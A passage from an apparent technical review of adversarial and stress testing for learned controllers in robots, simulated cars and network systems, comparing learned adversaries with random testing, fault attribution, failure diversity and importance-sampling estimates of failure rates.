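*Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) matched the powers more closely. Its random and learned disturbances altered the same quantities within the same ranges, including sensor readings, the controller's actions and motor torques. The researchers tested three kinds of controller in simulation and measured how often the robot completed its task without falling.

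| Disturbances during the controller's training | Success under random disturbances | Success under learned disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 0% |
| Random | 94.4% | 0% |
| Learned | 97.4% | 95.7% |

In the second row, a controller trained with random disturbances coped with 94.4 percent of random tests but failed every time against learned disturbances of the same size. Random testing would have badly underestimated how easily a disturbance could make it fall.

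But random testing would still have found a first failure sooner. The controller failed in 5.6 percent of random episodes, so a random tester would need about 18 episodes on average. To beat that, the adversary would have to train in 16 episodes or fewer, which isn't realistic for a neural network. If training took 2,500 episodes, the adversary would need to cause about 150 failures to match what random testing would find in the same total number of episodes, including training.

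Much of the adversary's power seems to come from timing its attacks, which a random tester can't do because it has no way of recognising when the robot is vulnerable. The adversary received a small penalty for every step at which it interfered, so it learned to save its attacks for those moments. In one example, it left the robot alone on flat ground, then made it fall by interfering briefly as the robot was about to climb some stairs.

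The adversary also had more information than the controller. It received all the controller's observations and quantities that can be known exactly only in simulation, such as the speed of the robot's body. That is acceptable for finding failures in simulation, but it makes the result a poor guide to how often a real robot would meet such disturbances.

The 95.7 percent in the last row is only an upper limit if Zhang and colleagues tested that controller against the adversary it trained with, because a new adversary might do more damage.

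### A fixed budget of 4,000 tests

*Dynasto* is one of the few studies that fix a total budget and count the adversary's training as part of it. It tests two learned controllers on a simulated two-lane road with one other car, which the adversary drives. At each step, the adversary can speed up, slow down, change lanes to the left or right, or do nothing. Each method had 4,000 tests, and the researchers repeated every comparison at least ten times.

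Only valid, distinct failures counted. A collision was invalid if the adversary caused it unfairly, for example by cutting in too close for the controller to react. Two collisions counted as the same failure if the cars' relative positions and speeds were nearly identical over the last eight steps.

The full method, which the paper is named after, has two stages. In the first, an adversary trains for 3,000 tests, and the program records the behaviour that led to each valid failure. In the second, the remaining 1,000 tests replay those behaviours from different starting positions, lanes, directions and speeds. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates so far, chooses these starting conditions.

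On both controllers, the results put the methods in the same order:

1. Random search, which drew a new action at every step, found fewer failures than a genetic algorithm that planned the adversary's actions in advance.
2. The trained adversary, which used all 4,000 tests without a second stage, beat that genetic algorithm.
3. The full two-stage method found at least 60 percent more valid failures than the trained adversary.

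The fairest comparison is between random search and the one-stage adversary, because both could use the same actions from the same narrow range of starting conditions. The two-stage method could also vary the starting conditions, which accounts for part of its larger lead over random search.

The adversary's lead over random search is good evidence that learning can be worth the share of a fixed budget it uses. But random search was weak here because it redrew its action at every step. The study included no random tester that held an action for several steps, and none that varied both the actions and the starting conditions.

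The second stage allows a more even comparison, because the researchers also ran it with random sampling in place of its genetic algorithm. Both versions used the same recorded behaviours and permitted starting conditions, and each ran 1,000 tests. The genetic algorithm did better on both controllers, finding 31 percent more failures on the second. This supports using guided search to choose starting conditions, but it doesn't test adversary training, because neither version trained an adversary during that stage.

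Both controllers were also fairly easy to break. They had trained for only 8,000 steps, and the two-stage method found about 200 distinct valid failures in each, or one for every 20 tests. The study therefore measures how many failures each method finds, but doesn't show whether random testing can find a rare failure at all, which is the hardest task for it.

The paper also tests an alternative it calls "co-evolution", in which the adversary and the search over starting conditions adapt at the same time. The controllers stay frozen, so this test provides no evidence about whether training a controller alongside its adversary helps to expose failures. Running the two stages one after the other found 11 percent more failures than co-evolution on the first controller and about 78 percent more on the second. The researchers attribute this to the greater stability of optimising one thing at a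 time.

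## Which of the failures found count against the controller?

A strong enough adversary can break any controller, so not every failure it finds counts against the controller. Shi and colleagues give the example of a 10,000-newton push, which is about twenty times the weight of a 50-kilogram robot and would topple it under any controller.

To decide whether a failure counts against the controller, a tester has to ask whether any controller could have avoided it, whether the situation could occur in use, and whether the tested controller was at fault. For the same failure, the answer can be yes to some of these questions and no to others.

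| Failure | Could any controller have survived? | Could it occur? | Was the controller at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 10,000-newton push topples a 50-kilogram robot | no | hardly | no |
| A pedestrian runs into a car that has already stopped | no | yes | no |
| Another driver cuts in too close, and the tested car brakes a little late | perhaps | yes | partly |
| The car in front brakes hard while the tested car is speeding up | yes | yes | yes |

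### When a controller can survive

Suppose that

$$x_{t+1} = 1.05\,x_t + u_t + w_t,$$

where the controller chooses $u_t$, of size at most 0.2, before it sees the adversary's push $w_t$. Left alone, any deviation from zero grows by 5 percent per step. An episode fails if $x$ leaves the range from −3 to 3.

If the adversary can push with a force of 0.25, no controller can prevent failure. Suppose $x$ starts at zero and the adversary pushes right at every step. The controller's best response is to push left with 0.2. That leaves a net push of 0.05, so $x_n = 1.05^n - 1$, which passes 3 at step 29.

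With a limit of 0.1, the controller can always push harder than the adversary by 0.1. The deviation grows by $0.05\,|x|$ per step, which is less than 0.1 when $x$ is within 2 of the centre. A good controller can recover from all of those states, so a failure that starts from one of them shows a flaw in the controller. From further out, the adversary can always force a failure.

| Adversary's limit | States a controller can save |
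|---|---|
| 0.05 | within 3 |
| 0.10 | within 2 |
| 0.15 | within 1 |
| 0.19 | within 0.2 |
| 0.25 | none |

The failures at 0.25 are still useful to an engineer as evidence about the motor rather than the controller. If the motor could push with 0.3 instead of 0.2, a controller could save every state within 1 of the centre.

The tester also has to judge the episode from its start. For example, a weak controller might set $u = -0.06\,x$, so that $x_{t+1} = 0.99\,x_t + w_t$. A steady push of 0.1 then carries $x$ from zero past 2 at step 23 and past 3 at step 36. A tester who looked only at the last 13 steps would be right that the failure was unavoidable by then, but would miss that a better controller would have kept $x$ from getting that far.

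Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR*, define the same idea for driving. They let $h$ be −1 while two cars keep a safe distance and a large positive number when they come too close, and compute

$$V(s) = \min_\pi \max_t h(s_t),$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all possible ways to drive the tested car from state $s$. If $V(s) \le 0$, some driver could avoid the collision. The states for which this holds form the largest feasible region, which corresponds to the range within 2 of the centre in the example. *FREA* (2024) uses this region as an upper limit on how aggressive the adversary may be.

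Traffic is too complicated to work out the region by hand, so Cui and colleagues train a neural network to estimate it from 300,000 recorded interactions. Where the estimate is wrong, the method either counts unavoidable crashes against the controller or discards real flaws.

### Limits on the adversary

Most testers cap what the adversary can do. Shi and colleagues based their caps on experience with robots in the field, and they also capped how fast an attack on their stronger controller could change. Each value in the attack could move by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds, so an orientation error took at least 0.4 seconds to swing from −3 to 3 degrees.

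It is sometimes easy to check whether a cap leaves the controller a chance. In the car-following study by Kuutti and colleagues, the lead car could brake at 6 metres per second squared, while a slippery road could limit the car behind to about 3.9. If both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, two seconds apart, and the lead car slows to its minimum speed of 17 metres per second, the 60-metre gap shrinks by about 7 metres when the car behind immediately brakes as hard as it can. If that car reacts half a second late, the gap shrinks by another 6.5 metres. The collisions in that speed range therefore look avoidable for a controller that keeps its distance.

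However, limiting the force of each push doesn't make the whole sequence plausible. Wind doesn't depend on whether a walking robot has a foot in the air, but an adversary that observes the robot's state can time its hardest push for that moment. Each push may be realistic on its own, but wind would almost never produce a sequence with that timing.

### Favouring likely disturbances

Adaptive stress testing builds plausibility into the adversary's reward. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, set out three cases. Without the optional hints, the reward at each step is

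$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the controller fails} \\ -\alpha & \text{if the episode ends without a failure} \\ \log P(a_t) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ is a large number, such as 10,000, and $P(a_t)$ is the probability of the disturbance $a_t$ in normal use. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the total reward of a failing episode reflects how likely its whole sequence of disturbances was.

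Suppose the adversary can cause a failure with either two disturbances that each have a probability of 1 in 1,000 or eight that each have a probability of 1 in 4. The two rare disturbances have a joint probability of 1 in a million and earn a total reward of −13.8, the natural log of that probability. The eight common ones have a joint probability of 1 in 65,536 and earn −11.1, so the adversary learns to use them.

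The result is only as reliable as the model behind $P$. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) tested a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. They assumed that pedestrians on average hold their course, wherever the car is, and penalised the adversary for departing from that. Real pedestrians usually avoid walking into cars, but in this model a pedestrian who keeps walking into the car's path counts as behaving normally. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that real behaviour could depend on the car's position and the pedestrian's attention.

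The reward also doesn't depend on whether the car could have avoided the collision. Corso, Du and colleagues ran the method on a crossing with two cars and two pedestrians in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), asking for up to 25 failures. It returned 25, all caused by a pedestrian. In a typical case, the first car had stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian then ran up to it.

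### Deciding who was at fault

Cars can cause the same problem as pedestrians. Kuutti and colleagues describe an earlier adversary, built by Behzadan and Munir, that drove into the tested car from behind at high speed. The tested car could hardly have escaped, and in a real crash the other driver would be to blame.

Corso and colleagues judged fault using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that defines safe distances and what each party must do when a gap becomes too small. They counted a collision only if the car had broken the rules for more than a chosen share of the episode. In a test with one pedestrian, the car was blameless in most collisions found with the ordinary reward. With the new reward, the car had broken the rules at some point in every collision, and in most for more than a quarter of the episode. In one collision, noisy sensors kept the car from stopping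 for a pedestrian who had stepped out in front of it.

A car can follow these rules and still have an avoidable collision. In one case, the car slowed down, and the pedestrian walked into its side as it passed. The car was blameless under the rules because it hadn't moved sideways, but a more cautious driver might have stopped.

*Dynasto* instead checks whether the other car left enough room. With its settings, the safe distance in metres between two cars in the same lane is

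$$d = \frac{v_f^2 - v_l^2}{10} + 0.2\,v_f + 5,$$

where $v_f$ and $v_l$ are the speeds of the following and leading cars in metres per second. A collision doesn't count if the adversary cut in or braked at less than this distance. At 25 metres per second, both cars need only 10 metres between them, or 0.4 seconds. (The controllers in the car-following study aimed for two seconds.) Many people would still blame the driver who cut in that close.

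The rules can also discard real flaws. As written, they reject a collision if the adversary accelerated while behind the tested car in the same lane at any earlier time. They do so even if the adversary then overtook, cut in with plenty of room and braked gently.

Two other methods test whether the crash was avoidable. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) calls a collision avoidable if, at any moment beforehand, the car had 5 metres of free space to one side or enough distance to stop (about 32 metres at 20 metres per second). Taken literally, this definition includes nearly every crash that begins on an open road, even if someone later steps out right in front of the car. The paper treats the measure as weak evidence of a correctable flaw.

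In *ScenePilot*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider the usual rule-based safe distances too conservative for testing, because they exclude near-crashes that a car could still avoid. Their score assumes that a car reacts instantly, brakes as hard as physics allows, and can also steer out of the way. For example, with one second left and a sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, a car can move 2.5 metres to the side. This approach keeps more of the real flaws, but it also includes crashes that only a car with no reaction time could have avoided.

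### Comparing the controller with another one

An adversary can avoid many of these rules if it has a second controller to compare with. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced a method called PAIRED, which trains three agents. The adversary designs a case, and both the protagonist and another agent, the antagonist, attempt it. The adversary's reward is the regret,

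$$\text{regret} = U(\text{antagonist}) - U(\text{protagonist}),$$

where $U$ is the total reward each agent earns in the task. If the case is impossible, both agents fail and the adversary earns nothing. It earns the most from cases that the antagonist handles well and the protagonist doesn't.

Dennis and colleagues compared this with an adversary that minimised the protagonist's reward. On Hopper, the adversary applied extra torques to the robot's joints, and its strength rose over 300 training iterations to match the robot's own. The reward-minimising adversary then drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training, while the PAIRED adversary kept the task solvable. In a maze task, the reward-minimising adversary built mazes with unreachable goals.

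PAIRED is a training method, but a tester can apply the same score to a frozen controller. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) does this with learned controllers for computer networks. One of them, Sage, decides how fast to send data. On a fast link that occasionally lost data, it achieved 94 percent less throughput than a conventional method called BBR. Since BBR coped with the same link, Sage's failure was avoidable. An adversary that only minimised Sage's reward might cut the connection, and then every method would fail.

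The adversary measures the performance gap between the learned controller and the best of several reference methods. Across three controllers, it found gaps 1.6 to 7 times as large as the best competing search did. On two of the three, the best competitor was uniform random testing, which found larger gaps than a method that searches directly for conditions that hurt the controller. So guided search may not beat random testing at finding avoidable failures if it optimises the wrong score.

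Hè and colleagues also prove that the regret of the case they find is at least

$$\max_e R(e) - \varepsilon - \delta,$$

where $\max_e R(e)$ is the largest regret in any permitted case, $\varepsilon$ is how far the search fell short of the best case it could have found, and $\delta$ is how far the references fall short of the best possible controller in the worst case. If every reference fails where a better controller would succeed, the measured regret is zero and the adversary ignores a real flaw.

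*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) shows how much the measured regret depends on the reference. It describes a search for weaknesses in TiZero, a strong agent that plays simulated football. On random game positions, the average regret was slightly negative because TiZero played better than every reference. The search still found positions where a reference did better, and the regret was larger with stronger references.

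Regret can also make bad luck look like a flaw in the controller. PAIRED compares the antagonist's best run with the protagonist's average. Suppose both agents succeed half the time, purely by chance, and each gets four runs. The antagonist has a 94 percent chance of at least one success, so the expected regret is 0.44 even though the agents are equally good.

Missing information causes a similar problem. In the earlier game where a controller guards its left or right side, the best it can do is guard each side half the time. But an agent that always guards the left succeeds against every push from the left, so the controller's regret for that push is 0.5, and the same holds on the right. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the term "irreducible regret" for the part that no single controller can remove. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*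 (2024) warns that regret can be high even when an agent already does as well as its observations allow.

The comparison also takes extra episodes. To test Sage, Hè and colleagues ran every network scenario four times, once with Sage and once with each of three references. A random tester that ran only Sage could try four times as many scenarios in the same number of episodes.

### Do simulated failures occur on real machines?

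An adversary exploits whatever makes the controller fail, including simulator errors, so the most direct way to check whether a failure is plausible is to reproduce it on hardware.

Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, looked for object shapes that make a robot arm's controller fail. Their method slightly deforms an object, such as a USB plug, by moving a few points on its surface while holding others fixed. It simulates the controller on many deformed versions, keeps the ones the controller fails on most and deforms them further. This is a search over test cases rather than a trained adversary. They then 3D-printed four of the shapes that caused the most failures and tested them on real arms, with 40 trials for each plug and 20 for each other object.

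| Object | Success with original shape | Success with altered shape |
|---|---|---|
| Plug, first altered shape | 90% | 22.5% |
| Plug, second altered shape | 90% | 55% |
| Mustard bottle | 80% | 30% |
| Screwdriver | 90% | 35% |

In simulation, the success rates for the two altered plugs were 25 and 45 percent. With 40 trials, a measured rate is typically off by 7 or 8 percentage points, so simulation and reality agree well. But four shapes are a small sample, and Goel and colleagues warn that failures may not carry over in every task.

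The plug failures were avoidable. After further training on the altered plugs in simulation, the controllers succeeded with them in 90 and 82.5 percent of real trials. A retrained controller that succeeds where the original failed is better evidence of a flaw in the original than any formula.

Random changes were also a strong baseline here. In simulated grasping of 22 household objects, the worst shapes found by the guided search cut the success rate by 76 percent on average, compared with 65 percent for random changes to points chosen in the same way.

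For legged robots, the best evidence is the attack by Shi and colleagues, described earlier, that worked both in simulation and on the real robot. It included no pushes because they couldn't accurately reproduce the simulated pushes on hardware. They also stopped the real robot before it hit the ground, to avoid damage.

The researchers then retrained the controller in simulation, with a 5 percent chance of facing the adversary instead of random disturbances. The new controller withstood newly trained adversaries with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, both in simulation and on the real robot. The original controller had failed with errors of up to 3 degrees, so that failure was avoidable as well as realistic.

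### Unlikely failures with a high cost

Shi and colleagues argue that testing a controller under highly improbable conditions reveals little about its subtler weaknesses. But an improbable failure can matter if it would do enough harm.

Suppose a delivery robot scrapes a wall in 1 of every 1,000 episodes, at a cost of $1,000, and causes a serious injury in 1 of every million, at a cost of $10 million. The scrapes cost an average of $1 per episode and the injuries $10. Adaptive stress testing would still favour the scrape, because it is a thousand times as likely. A cap on the adversary could keep the search from finding the injury at all if the conditions that cause it lie outside the permitted range.

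*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) uses a reward that depends on both how severe and how likely a failure is. One simple way to combine them is to add the logarithm of the failure's cost to the final reward. The total is then the logarithm of the product of probability and cost, so the adversary looks for the failure that contributes most to the expected cost. In the delivery example, that would be the injury, but if the tester valued an injury at less than $1 million, the adversary would go back to looking for scrapes.

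## Does an adversary find every kind of failure, and can it say how often they occur?

One avoidable failure is enough to show that a controller has a flaw. An engineer who wants to repair the controller also needs to find its other flaws, and anyone deciding whether to use it needs to know how often it fails. An adversary that learns to cause as many failures as possible isn't well suited to finding the other flaws or estimating how often the controller fails.

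### Why one attack crowds out the others

Suppose an adversary has tried two attacks. A push from the left makes the controller fail in 90 percent of episodes, and a push from the right does so in 80 percent. If the adversary pushes from the left in a share $m$ of its episodes, its success rate is

$$0.9\,m + 0.8\,(1-m) = 0.8 + 0.1\,m,$$

which is highest when $m = 1$. Training therefore tends to eliminate the push from the right, although it works nearly as well and may expose a different flaw. If both attacks worked equally well, every mixture would earn the same reward, and chance events early in training could decide which attack survives.

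In Kuutti and colleagues' car-following tests, each training run tended to settle on one way of causing collisions, and the methods differed considerably between runs. In one run, the lead car kept speeding up and slowing down until the car behind came close while accelerating hard, then braked at full strength. In another, the lead car slowed down, waited for the follower to slow down too, accelerated to its top speed, and braked once the follower was rushing to catch up.

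Both attacks work because the follower tends to speed up to close a long gap. Fixing that flaw might stop both, so counting different attacks can overstate the number of flaws.

The adversary received a bonus for acting randomly, but with a weight of only 0.0001. A larger bonus might not have helped much, because the adversary drew each acceleration from a bell curve centered on one value, so extra randomness would mostly have made its current strategy less precise.

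A search that doesn't train a second agent can also keep finding the same few kinds of failure. In one of the driving experiments by Xu and colleagues, a genetic algorithm started from roads on which the controller had failed during training and altered them to raise the risk of failure estimated by a predictor. Of the 50 roads it proposed per run, 36.8 on average made the controller fail, but 33.0 of those were copies of roads already in the training log. The other 3.8 failures were of 1.1 kinds on average, judged by how the car left the road. When the same predictor instead ranked a fresh pool of random roads, it led to an average of 12.2 new failures of 4.8 kinds.

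Less accurate predictors found more kinds of failure with the genetic algorithm. Xu and colleagues suggest that their noisier scores let the search drift away from roads it already knew, while the accurate predictor kept sending it back to the same crash. (The number of kinds depends on how finely one groups the failures, so they compared the methods at every setting from 2 to 40 groups.)

### Getting adversaries to look elsewhere

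The simplest remedy is to train several adversaries from different random seeds. A 95 percent chance of finding a particular attack at least once requires 14 runs if one run in five would find it, and about 300 if one in a hundred would.

Training an adversary with more random seeds may reveal few new kinds of failure. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking player to score against the computer-controlled goalie in an ice hockey video game. The goalie may not be a neural network, but the attacker's problem is the same. Of 20 runs with different seeds, 9 settled on a snapshot from the left of the goal and 11 on a backhand shot from the right.

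Fuchs and colleagues then trained a population of attackers one after another. After training each attacker, they recorded its most common type of shot and its average shooting position over 100 goals. Later attackers earned no reward for scoring with the same type of shot from within 2 metres of that position. In each of two experiments, the first ten attackers found both of the earlier strategies and eight new ones. Training the ten attackers took 14 hours in one of the experiments. Six of the strategies from the first run of the method matched exploits that human testers had discovered.

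Returns diminished as the population grew. All of the first ten attackers scored often enough to count, but only 3 of the last 11 did in a run of 30. The two experiments also found partly different strategies, so even this method's results depend on the seed. For the same reason, Fuchs and colleagues warn that a repair may not have worked even if the strategy doesn't reappear.

The method also requires someone to define "different" before seeing the failures. One attacker shot from two positions, depending on where it started. About a third of its shots came from outside the 2-metre circle around its average shooting position, so later attackers could still earn rewards for copying those shots. Other attackers scored without shooting, and the program at first missed this because it logged only the positions of shots.

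Another remedy is to reward novelty directly. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) tried this with two searches over starting conditions. Novelty search favours starts that lead to unfamiliar behaviour, regardless of how well the controller does. MAP-Elites divides behaviour into a grid, keeps the start with the lowest reward in each cell, and generates new starts by altering those it has kept. For Lunar Lander, the grid's two axes were the spacecraft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touched the ground.

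With 5,000 tests per run, MAP-Elites filled 189 percent more cells with failures on Lunar Lander than random testing did, and novelty search filled 138 percent more. The fuzzers in the MDPFuzz replication had only matched random testing on this task. On the two-legged walker and the taxi, neither method found significantly more kinds of failure than random testing, and novelty search found 23 percent fewer failures on the taxi.

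The gain on Lunar Lander also depends on how it is measured. Mazouni and colleagues compared the final states of failed episodes and found that those from the two novelty methods were up to 30 percent closer together than those from random testing. They suggest that the spacecraft first touched down in many different places but then often hit the same edge of the landscape.

A tester can also reward failure and variety together. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, extended Indago, the tool that alters old failures to raise their predicted risk. Their version also rewards tests that differ from those already chosen. In parking, it found more kinds of failure than the original (7 against 5) but fewer failures in total (10 against 14.5; all figures are medians over 50 runs). In driving, it found 5.5 kinds against 3. On the humanoid, both versions found one kind.

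These methods widen the search, but a tester using them still cannot know whether the list of failures is complete. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, a 2026 paper on estimating failure probabilities, observes that searches based on optimisation or reinforcement learning usually cover only a limited part of the possible failures.

### Turning an adversary's failures into a failure rate

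An adversary's success rate depends on the cases it chooses. To estimate the controller's failure rate, the tester has to correct for how much more often those cases appear in the adversary's tests than in the test distribution.

Let $P(x)$ be the probability of case $x$ in the test distribution, $Q(x)$ the probability that the adversary chooses it, and $f(x)$ the probability that the controller then fails. The failure rate is

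$$p = \sum_x P(x)\,f(x) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,f(x).$$

The second sum is an average over the adversary's choices. The tester can therefore let the adversary choose the cases, count each failure as $w = P(x)/Q(x)$ instead of 1, and divide the total by the number of tests. This method is called importance sampling. If the adversary chooses a case 1,000 times as often as it would normally occur, a failure in that case counts as 1/1,000.

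The estimated failure rate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, only if the adversary has some chance of choosing every case that can fail. Suppose the controller always fails in two separate regions, A and B, and nowhere else. Each region has a probability of 1 in 10,000, so the true failure rate is 0.0002. The adversary has found A and draws all its tests from there, so it never samples B.

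Every test fails, and every failure has a weight of 0.0001, so the estimate is exactly 0.0001, half the true rate. Because every test gives the same value, the measured error is zero, and more tests from the same adversary would give the same wrong estimate. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) calls this danger "unnoticed systematic underestimation".

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) gives a similar example with two failure regions, where the estimate looks precise because the sampler covers only one. Like *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, it concerns systems whose inner workings the tester can't inspect.

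A standard safeguard is to draw some tests from the test distribution. If 10 percent come from there and 90 percent from the adversary, the weight becomes

$$w(x) = \frac{P(x)}{0.1\,P(x) + 0.9\,Q(x)} \le \frac{P(x)}{0.1\,P(x)} = 10.$$

Each failure now counts at most ten times, and every case that can occur has some chance of being selected. In the example, a test has a 0.00001 probability of landing in region B, where a failure counts ten times, so B contributes the missing 0.0001. Region A still contributes 0.0001, so the estimate is correct on average.

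The estimate is correct on average but can be inaccurate in a single run. With 10,000 tests, about 90 percent of runs never hit B and give an estimate near 0.0001. Most of the other runs hit it once and give about 0.0011, more than five times the true rate. The next table shows how many tests are needed to bring the typical error down to 10 percent.

| Source of the tests | Average estimate | Tests needed |
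|---|---|---|
| Test distribution only | 0.0002 | 500,000 |
| Adversary that knows only A | 0.0001 | no number is enough |
| 90% that adversary, 10% test distribution | 0.0002 | 2.5 million |
| 90% adversary that uses A and B equally, 10% test distribution | 0.0002 | about 11 |

An adversary that covers both regions makes the estimate possible with very few tests, while one that covers only A requires five times as many as random testing. The tester can't tell from the adversary's own results whether it covers both. The random tests alone give some protection. If 1,000 of them produce no failures outside A, the rate of missed failures is below 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence, although that limit is 30 times the rate of failures in A.

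Corso and colleagues point out that the ideal sampler would choose failing cases in proportion to how often they normally occur. Testers can't build it directly because they would need to know the failure rate they are trying to estimate. Learning a good approximation takes many examples of failures, which a good controller rarely produces.

The correction is harder for an adversary that pushes at every step, because the weight is the product of the ratios for all its pushes. If the adversary always draws its push uniformly from the right-hand half of the permitted range, each ratio is one half, and after 30 steps the weight is about one in a billion. An adversary that always gives the same push in the same state is even harder to correct for, because it leaves out almost every sequence of pushes that could occur.

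### Estimating the risk of two controllers

Uesato and colleagues avoided the problem of long sequences by choosing only starting conditions. They reused the predictor from their search for failures, but a sampler that always picked the most dangerous start would have been useless for estimating a rate. They therefore sampled more broadly:

1. Draw a starting condition $x$ from the test distribution.
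2. Keep it with probability $\sqrt{\hat f(x)}$, where $\hat f(x)$ is the predicted probability of failure. Otherwise, draw again.
3. Run the controller from the chosen start. If it fails, add $1/\sqrt{\hat f(x)}$ to a running total.
4. Divide the total by the number of episodes, then multiply by the average of $\sqrt{\hat f}$ over a large sample of starts. This average requires no simulation.

For example, the method keeps a start with a 1 percent predicted chance of failure one time in ten (the square root of 0.01), and a failure from that start counts ten times as much as one from a start with a 100 percent prediction. Using the square root minimizes the estimate's random error if the predictions are exact. With wrong predictions, the estimate is still correct on average as long as no prediction is zero, but it may take many more episodes to become accurate.

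Uesato and colleagues measured how many episodes each method needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three 95 percent of the time.

| Method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Sampling with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The predictor reduced the number of episodes needed to estimate the failure rate about 15-fold in driving and 34-fold on the humanoid. These savings are much smaller than those for finding a first failure, which took a median of 33 episodes on the humanoid, because an estimate requires sampling all the common kinds of failure and not just the easiest to find.

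Uesato and colleagues infer from the accuracy of the estimates that the predictor covered the failures well. That inference is sound here because they had measured the true rates separately, with 5 million random episodes in driving and 20 million on the humanoid. Without such a check, a tester might not notice that an estimated failure rate is too low because the predictor missed some failures. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but expect it to be smaller when the predictor is trained on weaker controllers, because it then usually overestimates the probability of failure. Their humanoid predictor also gives higher failure probabilities to starting conditions unlike those in its training data.

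If random testing, run in parallel as a safeguard, finds at least several failures, they suggest using its estimate instead.

Choosing the safest of several controllers requires less accurate estimates, because only their order matters. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid controller from different points in training. After 500,000 episodes, random testing had recorded no failures for 36 of them, so it gave no basis for choosing among those 36. Sampling with the predictor soon identified the weak versions, and the version it selected was more than three times as robust as the one chosen using random testing.

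### Checking a search against every case

In a simple enough task, a tester can run every case on a grid and see exactly what a search missed, as Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues did for Lunar Lander. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) did the same for a simulated car performing a J-turn, in which the car reverses, spins through 180 degrees and drives off forwards. A trial passed if the car turned to within 10 degrees of the target and had stopped spinning and sliding by the end of the manoeuvre.

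The grid combined four kinds of weather, four waiting times before the start, four reverse speeds at which the car begins to steer, three angles at which it begins to straighten out, two times of day and three follow-up periods. Of the resulting 1,152 trials, 195 (16.9 percent) passed. The controller had succeeded 90.11 percent of the time under the conditions used to develop it. Neither figure measures how often it would succeed on real roads, because the grid gives fog as much weight as clear weather and includes settings that people might never choose.

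Chandra Shekar and colleagues then replayed the results to test an adaptive search. The search follows fixed rules and doesn't train an adversary. It first tries the extreme values of every condition. Wherever two trials along one axis have different outcomes, it tests points between them until it finds the boundary. It then probes the middle of the grid and tests all the neighbours of each passing trial.

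The search stopped after 631 trials, leaving 521, or 45 percent of the grid, untested. It found 181 of the 195 passing trials. The 14 it missed were in two groups at higher reverse speeds, one with 12 passes in 96 trials and the other with 2 in 96. The search had run 36 trials in the first group and 32 in the second, and all of them failed.

On average, 631 trials chosen at random from the same grid would have included only about 107 passing trials. But they would have had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing the first group completely, and about an 80 percent chance of including at least one of the two passing trials in the second. Random sampling would therefore have been better at finding the isolated exceptions, although the adaptive search was much better at mapping the main safe region.

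The search skipped one combination of reverse speed and steering angle entirely, yet it got a perfect score of 1 on a common measure of coverage, which counts how many of the possible values of each condition the search has tried. A second measure, the share of the boundary between passing and failing trials that the search had found, gave 0.928, but computing it required the results of the full grid.

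A tester who treated every untested trial as a failure would have erred on the side of caution, rejecting 14 safe ones. If the controller had instead passed almost every trial and failed in two small groups of them, the same kind of search could have missed the failures.

Even the full grid leaves gaps, because it includes only reverse speeds of 6, 10, 14 and 18 metres per second. Adding one more condition with four values would quadruple the number of trials to 4,608. Time of day and the follow-up period had almost no effect on the pass rate. Without them, the grid would have needed only 192 trials, fewer than a third of the number the adaptive search used.
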